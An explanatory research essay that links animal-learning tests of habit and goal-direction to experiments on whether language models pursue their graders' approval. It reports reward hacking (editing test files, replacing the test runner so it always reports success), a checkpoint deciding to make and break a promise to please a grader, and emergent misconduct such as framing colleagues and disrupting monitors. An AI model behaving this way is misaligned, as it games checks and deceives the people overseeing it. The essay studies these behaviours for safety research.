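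Rare outcomes take far more runs to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is one in 512, an experimenter has an 18 per cent chance of seeing such an agent in 100 runs and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

### Degrading the contingency

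The agents that resemble the corner-only arm may still be walking to the corner out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as one that an animal performs with its goal in memory, and a habit as a more automatic behaviour that doesn't require this. Repetition can turn an action into a habit.

One test weakens the link between action and reward. Hammond first trained all his rats with a strong positive contingency between pressing and water. He then moved them to weaker, zero or negative contingencies, and they pressed less. In the zero condition, a press was as likely to produce water as before, but water was now equally likely without a press. A lower chance of water per press therefore cannot explain why these rats slowed down.

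Free rewards can also make an animal press less by filling it up. In the version described in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second had a 0.05 chance of producing a food pellet, and each second without a press had the same chance. For a rat that pressed in half the seconds, the free pellets would double its food from 0.025 to 0.05 pellets per second. Researchers can control for this by giving free rewards of a different kind in a comparison session, as *Controlling one's world* did with two juices in an experiment on primates. The animal gets extra juice in both sessions, but only free juice of the same kind it earns weakens the link between its action and that juice.

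The mouse experiment in *Adolescent cocaine self-administration induces habit behavior in adulthood* solved the problem differently, by delivering free food at the rate each mouse had earned it the day before. This kept the amount of food about the same, but the mouse's response no longer produced it. Holding one feature of reward constant tends to change another, so animal researchers face the same kind of choice as the designer of the key-only and corner-only arms.

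The test usually reveals nothing about an agent with frozen weights. If the agent neither observes its rewards nor remembers them, changing when they arrive can't affect its behaviour. An agent that observes them might adapt within an episode. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes changes carried by a language model's current input, which disappear in a new conversation, from lasting changes in its weights. Adaptation with frozen weights would be the first kind of change.

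An agent that is still learning can respond, but the result may mislead. When contingency is zero, a simple policy-gradient agent's average update is zero, so it will tend to keep its old behaviour apart from random drift. A rat that kept pressing might have a habit, whereas the agent would keep going to the corner because of its learning rule, whatever its goal. Penalising each move would give it a reason to stop, but the experimenter would then also be measuring the effect of the penalty.

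Longer training can also slow an agent's response to a change in rewards. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent with a flexible policy and a simpler default policy that gradually absorbed frequent behaviour. The longer they trained it, the more slowly it gave up a rewarded action after the rewards changed. They write in the main text that rewards became independent of the action, but in a figure caption that rewards stopped, so the simulation may be closer to extinction than to Hammond's procedure.

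Measuring how fast a learning agent changes requires an identical copy that continues with the original contingency. Schulz and Scheuber point out that when learning is the outcome being measured, the copies must share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience as well as their weights.

### Making the action cancel the reward

In an omission test, the animal receives food unless it performs the action. If food would otherwise arrive with probability 0.05 each second, pressing reduces that probability to zero, so the contingency is −0.05. Hammond's rats also pressed less when he made the contingency negative.

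A rat that keeps pressing under these conditions loses food by doing so, which suggests that the current relation between pressing and food does not control its behaviour. Stopping is harder to interpret, because the rat may understand that pressing now cancels food, or its habit may have weakened now that food no longer follows a press. To separate the effect of cancelling food from the effect of ending the old rewards, researchers need a yoked control group, which receives the same food whatever it does. Church's objection applies to this control too.

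With frozen weights, omission has the same limitation as degradation. An agent that is still learning should eventually avoid an action that cancels its reward, though it may be slow to start. As in the two-button task, the average update is tiny when the agent almost always takes the same action. An agent that goes to the corner 99 per cent of the time may therefore seem resistant to change only because it rarely avoids the corner and gets the reward for doing so.

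The test also can't easily show which goal the agent had beforehand. Penalising visits to the corner teaches the agent a new rule, which its behaviour will increasingly reflect as the test goes on.

### Devaluing the outcome

The third test keeps the action the same and changes how much the animal wants the reward it earns. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other an aversion to the free food.

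When the rats could press again but received no food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the other food. Both groups had acquired an aversion and eaten the same two foods, so neither experience could explain the difference. A later test, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The main test had to withhold food because a rat that pressed and received a food it disliked could learn to stop, even if it had been pressing out of habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food kept pressing when no food came, although they visited the food tray less, which showed that the aversion had worked. When pressing delivered the disliked food again, the rats that had received saline instead of a test drug pressed less.

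Adams and Dickinson's result is good evidence that the rats' pressing depended on what it produced, but the opposite result would be weaker evidence of a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that devaluation and degradation can confirm that an action is goal-directed, but that researchers have no equally established test for habits. They argue that a habit should also depend on the particular stimulus that triggers it, and they found this dependence in rats that had learned different responses to two signals.

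It is also unclear how reliably training produces habits. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies have found actions still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. An experimenter therefore can't infer from long training alone that an agent has a habit.

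*Predictive representations* also explains the distinction in terms of reinforcement learning. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and evaluates them, while a model-free agent stores preferences for the actions themselves. If a model-based agent has separate models of the environment and reward, the experimenter can set the key's value to zero and freeze everything else. An agent that planned its route to reach the key should immediately stop making the trip. A frozen model-free agent has no such value to edit, so it will carry on as before, whether it was seeking the key or the corner.

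For an agent that can still learn, the experimenter could follow Adams and Dickinson's method more closely. One copy of the key-and-corner agent would start next to a key in the middle of the board and receive a penalty for touching it. A second copy would start next to an empty top-right corner and receive the same penalty for entering it. A third would receive penalties for touching an unrelated object. The experimenter would then freeze all three and test them on the original boards from distant squares, without rewards.

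If the original agent sought the corner, the copy with the devalued corner should make the trip least often; if it sought the key, the copy with the devalued key should. The third copy shows how much penalties reduce movement in general. But the network's behaviours share weights, so a penalty next to the corner could make the agent less likely to take the whole route, even if it doesn't predict where the route leads. The experimenter could test for this by adding walls so that reaching the corner requires moves the penalties are unlikely to have affected. If the agent still avoids the corner, it is more likely to be responding to the destination than to the moves.

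## Testing language models for goals tied to their graders

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on the code it writes. The intended goal is to do what the user or developer wants, and the proxy goal is to do whatever the grader rewards. A model pursuing either goal earns the same reward as long as the grader scores answers correctly.

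Developers can't separate serving the user from pleasing the grader in training, as the experimenter separated the two goals in the grid-world by moving the key, because anything they reward is by definition something the grader rewards. If they correct a grader that favours sloppy code, a model whose goal is the grader's approval will start writing tidy code. For the same reason, a crossed design can't include an arm that rewards serving the user but not pleasing the grader. Researchers can, however, change what a trained model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

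### Pleasing a grader and exploiting one

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition also covers graders outside training, such as a program that scores a safety test or monitors a model in use. It doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval so that its developers won't modify it.

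Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeker might do careful, honest work because it believes the grader rewards that. Reward hacking doesn't require a concept of a grader. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

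A yoked comparison would not show whether a model that skips tests has learned a narrow habit or a general goal of pleasing graders.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, argues that some of the others are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so. A model that follows graders in an experiment could have any of these motives.

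Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42 per cent. The checkpoints therefore acted to satisfy a grader in at least some transcripts without mentioning one.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also give misleading results. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a conflict as a test and follow the user's request because it predicts that the real grader will reward doing so. Højmark and colleagues show an example of GPT-5.5 doing this.

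### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning to change models' beliefs. This method trains a model on computer-generated articles, memos and textbooks that treat an invented claim as true. In one set, the invented claim was that OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, than for ordinary loops. The documents described only what the grader rewarded. If they had shown models writing comprehensions, a finetuned model might simply have copied them.

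Teaching a model about one party's preferences was not enough to identify whom it was trying to please. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions to please them. Likewise, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too.

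The team solved this by teaching each model about two parties with opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and an opposing authority prefers loops, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The opposing authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. The fictional law served as a control because it had little to do with the model's usual situation. The team repeated the procedure for single or double quotation marks and for two styles of handling errors.

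The grader gap compares how often the two copies use the same feature:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the opponent doesn't − rate when the opponent wants it and the grader doesn't

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 40 per cent. The grader gap is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −30 percentage points and the model would tend to follow the opponent.

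The team also measured the gap in log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can get only slightly closer to that limit. In log-odds, the 8-point gap between 98 and 90 per cent is larger (1.69) than the 30-point gap between 70 and 40 per cent (1.25).

A simple model shows what the comparison can detect. Let *b* be the log-odds of using comprehensions before finetuning, and let *s* be any general effect of reading so much about them. If a preference of the grader shifts the log-odds by *g*, and a preference of the opponent shifts them by *d*, then:

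first copy = b + s + g − d

second copy = b + s − g + d

grader gap = 2(g − d)

The general effect cancels out because the gap depends only on the difference between the two parties' influence. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

### The trend during o3's training

The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the team finetuned 36 models, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

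Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint against each of the three opponents. The gap changed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. This counts against the idea that the later model had simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

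The team estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had grown for each of the three pairs involving the grader. These estimates account for the limited number of answers from each model, but not for chance differences between training runs. The team ran only one finetune for most settings. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model and got final rates between 82 and 86 per cent, which is reassuring, although any two of the five document sets shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. More importantly, all four checkpoints came from one reinforcement-learning run, so the sample size for the claim that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is one.

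The later checkpoint might also have been better at using what it had read. Its reasoning mentioned the documents' claims more often, so the team repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But on each of the ten tasks added for this part of the study, no more than 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's answers met this condition, so those answers may not represent its usual behaviour.

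Another possibility is that a model with more coding experience associates style rules more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which would be at least as closely associated with code, but they haven't run the test.

### Honesty under each belief

The same method can test more serious behaviour than a choice of quotation marks. In a task called Broken Promises, a model needs a restricted tool to finish some code, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the same claims with the grader and the leadership swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The log-odds are calculated from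 these rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a transcript the team selected as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership would treat any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make a promise and break it.

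The late checkpoint's 87 per cent rate of dishonesty was close to its original rate. The rate changed much more with the documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The team suspects that exposure to so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, which is the kind of general effect that *s* represents.

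The documents described situations similar to the one in Broken Promises, so the test doesn't show how far the effect extends. In a second task, which put models under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This is some evidence that the effect isn't confined to promises.

### Checking the method on known dispositions

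The accuracy of a grader gap is hard to judge unless the model's goal is already known. The team therefore trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each copy favoured. For comprehensions, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users.

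The method did less well with the user-pleasing copy. On the other three sets of tasks, this copy's average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The team attributes this to weaker training, which also had to overcome the original gpt-oss-120b's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, and the gap did move towards users compared with the original model. But the existing preference also means that a positive grader gap can't be attributed to a model's most recent training unless the experimenter measures the gap before that training.

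A further check used two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained separately, which had learned to pass coding tests by changing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another model with public weights, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the hacker. Before the comparison with the grader gaps, Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

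These before-and-after comparisons don't show that rewarding the hacks increased the gap. The hackers differed from the original models in everything that reinforcement learning had changed, including the effects of long practice on code that a grader scored. Copies of the original models trained on the same problems with the hacks blocked might also have developed a larger gap.

The finetuning can also change the behaviour under study. After reading the documents, the gpt-oss hacker edited test files in only 2 per cent of attempts at a hackable task, the same rate as the original model. It still hacked sometimes, passing an impossible test 39 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the original.

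### Matched beliefs and matched rewards

The two finetuned copies resemble a yoked pair in that they start from the same checkpoint and train on nearly equal amounts of material. The team used 4,600 documents for each party's preference, and across 24 such collections the totals differed by fewer than 450 tokens out of about 10.2 million. But the team matched the material about each party, and neither copy receives any reward during the finetuning.

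Both copies therefore have the same reward history, so comparing them can't show which part of it mattered. If late o3 sides with the grader, it may have learned to do so because its rewards depended on pleasing graders. Or reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency it already had, as random rewards strengthened Qwen's habit of writing code. The grader gap would be the same in either case, so, like a probe episode, it shows what a model pursues after training but not how the model came to pursue it.

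### Whether hacking spreads to other misconduct

Researchers have to vary the training itself to investigate causes. Several have done this while studying whether models that learn to hack their graders also start misbehaving in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, then trained them on coding tasks where those hacks earned reward. According to two later studies, the models went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. The documents did not increase misconduct without the reinforcement learning, and preventing the hacks during training stopped the misconduct from spreading. This suggests that hacking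 was part of the cause, but neither later study describes an arm of the Anthropic experiment that equalised how often the models earned reward.

One of those studies is a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used two sizes each of the open models Olmo and GPT-OSS. It compared the hackers with a no-hack baseline, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled. When documents were the models' only source of information about the hacks, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the Olmo hackers' rates of misconduct for two runs of each model.

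| Model and run | Frame Colleague test | Monitor Disruption test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Frame Colleague accounts for most of the increase. In the first run it contributes 65/6 = 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so the high average doesn't mean the model misbehaved across all frames.

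Misbehavior also increased in the controls. The documents alone had this effect on Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning. The no-hack version of Olmo 7B misbehaved slightly more too, which made it less clear that hacking had caused the high score in run 1. In another version of the experiment, which combined the documents with prompts describing the hacks, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack but misbehaved significantly less. So a model can learn to hack for reward without becoming worse in other ways.

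Golechha and colleagues don't report matching reward frequency between the hackers and the baseline, and the frequencies probably differed. They had removed the easy problems, so a model that couldn't hack would often have received no reward for its code. This could also have affected how much it learned, because training skipped any group of answers that all received the same reward.

Suppose the program samples eight answers to each problem. A model that solves 2 per cent of problems honestly will have at least one success in only 15 per cent of its groups. A model that is learning to hack and succeeds half the time will have both successes and failures in more than 99 per cent of its groups. Leaving aside a smaller reward for correct formatting, the hacking model would get useful updates from over six times as many groups. Its behaviour elsewhere might change more partly because its weights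 had changed more.

Hackers and baselines may also differ in when they are tested. In most of their experiments, Golechha and colleagues tested each hacker soon after its hacking peaked. A baseline that never hacks has no such peak, so a fair comparison would test it after the same number of updates as the hacker.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the synthetic documents. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many hackable coding tasks and let the models find the hacks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The model also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, which defeated some tests that had seemed impossible to evade with a single trick.

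Both models also hacked more often on unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no other misconduct. They scored near zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. These results compare the trained models with the untrained ones, which had received none of this reward. Matching reward frequency matters more for interpreting the increase in hacking on new tasks than for interpreting the absence of other misconduct. GPT-OSS already had some tendency to hack, which uninformative reward might have strengthened, whereas neither frequent reward nor reward for hacking produced other misconduct.

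Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks but only a slight drive to use them. In one maze task, a model could find the code that calculated its reward by searching the computer's files. It rarely looked, but when it found the code, it usually exploited it.

This seems to conflict with the large grader gap in Redwood's gpt-oss hacker, which started from the same base model but may not be the same trained copy. Both results can be right, because finetuning on documents gives a model information about what the grader rewards, while the maze required the model to find it. A model might act on that information when it has it but not be inclined or able to look for it. The grader gaps also came from coding problems, where Yudelson and Ivanov found the most hacking.

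This kind of misconduct can develop without reward. Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their base models broadly misaligned by supervised finetuning alone. Golechha and colleagues got an increase of about 4 percentage points in Olmo 32B by finetuning it on insecure code. These models resemble Schulz's clones, which imitated answers without receiving reward. A model that hacks and also misbehaves elsewhere may therefore have been affected by repeatedly producing hacks, whether or not the hacks earned reward.

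### The same reward with a different prompt

Researchers can also look for causes by keeping the reward rule and changing how they describe the hack in the prompt. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, or even ask it to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov list this among the measures that worked in the Anthropic study.

If a model learns to hack equally well under two prompts but misbehaves elsewhere after training with only one of them, rewarding the hack can't be enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the prompt must also matter. Contingency could still be a cause, because the prompt changes which other behaviours the reward depends on.

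Suppose hacking passes the tests 90 per cent of the time and honest work passes 20 per cent of the time. The contingency of reward on hacking is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, whatever the prompt. But the contingency on obedience depends on what the model was asked to do:

| Prompt | Contingency on hacking | Contingency on obeying the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Please hack" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Don't hack" | 0.7 | −0.7 |

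Under the second prompt, the model earns more by disobeying. If misconduct spreads only in that case, it could be because training rewarded disobedience. As with the key and the corner, one action fits two descriptions, and the reward rule alone doesn't determine which the model learns from.

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B under six versions of the prompt. Some asked it to hack or said hacking was fine, others forbade hacking or called it misaligned, and the rest were neutral or added nothing. The model learned to hack under all six. They report the most misconduct under "inoculation prompts", which would be the opposite of the Anthropic result. But they use this phrase sometimes for all six versions and sometimes for only the permissive ones, so the direction of the effect is unclear. They also ran each version only once.

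The six runs were not matched for reward either, because the model learned to hack sooner when the prompt asked it to. After the same number of updates, it would have earned more reward and practised hacking more under that prompt. Comparing the models after the same number of rewarded hacks would reduce this difference, but the models would then differ in how much training they had received.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they added prompts that condemned hacking in extreme terms while the tasks still rewarded it. The model briefly hacked less and earned less reward, then went back to hacking. After about 50 updates, its scores on the misconduct tests had hardly changed. Here, rewarding a model for disobeying an explicit order did not make it misbehave more widely. But the model had learned to hack before it saw the order, and its reasoning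 never mentioned the order, so it may have been ignoring the prompt rather than learning to defy it.

### A yoked arm for hacking studies

Adding a yoked arm to these studies would help separate the effect of rewarding hacks from the effect of reward frequency. The proposal that follows is untested. It needs at least three copies of one checkpoint:

- **Hacking.** The model trains on problems whose tests it can hack, and earns reward whenever the tests pass.
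- **Yoked.** The model sees the same problems, prompts and flawed tests. For each group of answers, it receives the rewards that its hacking partner earned on that problem, in random order.
- **No-hack.** The model trains on the same problems with the flaws repaired, and earns reward for genuine solutions.

Copying the rewards group by group gives the yoked model the same average and spread of reward as its partner, and the program will skip the same groups in both arms. The experimenter would then measure hacking and misconduct in all three models, and use pairs of contrasting documents to measure their grader gaps. These invented results assume a starting gap of 30 points:

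| Hacking | Yoked | No-hack | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 32 | 35 | Rewarding hacks increased reward-seeking |
| 85 | 32 | 80 | Rewarding success increased it, whether or not the model hacked |
| 85 | 80 | 35 | Frequent reward was enough, even when it was uninformative |
| 85 | 80 | 80 | All three kinds of training increased it, so the cause may be something they share |

In the second row, the grader gap grew during o3's training even though that run was meant to improve its capabilities, not to teach it to hack. Ordinary reward for passing tests might be enough to give a model goals tied to its graders.

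In the first row, the yoked model would also have practised hacking much less than its partner. To separate the effects of reward and practice, the experimenter could train two more copies on the hacking model's recorded answers, as Schulz did with scripted answers. One copy would receive rewards for the hacks, and the other the same number of rewards at random. If misconduct increased equally in both, producing the hacks would probably matter more than being rewarded for them.

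Uninformative reward could also make the yoked model write nonsense. Golechha and colleagues found that the original misconduct tests sometimes counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment, so they replaced the judges with a stricter one. The experimenter would also need a stricter judge, or the yoked model might appear misaligned when it was only incoherent.

A two-sided sign-flip test needs at least six independent sets, which would require 18 reinforcement-learning runs. Measuring the grader gap for one coding feature and one opposing authority would take two document finetunes per run, or 36 in all, as many as Højmark and colleagues used for a single o3 checkpoint. Repeating the hacking and yoked arms with prompts that permit or forbid hacking would take more runs, but it would show whether the prompt affects misconduct only when reward depends on hacking, or also when it doesn't.
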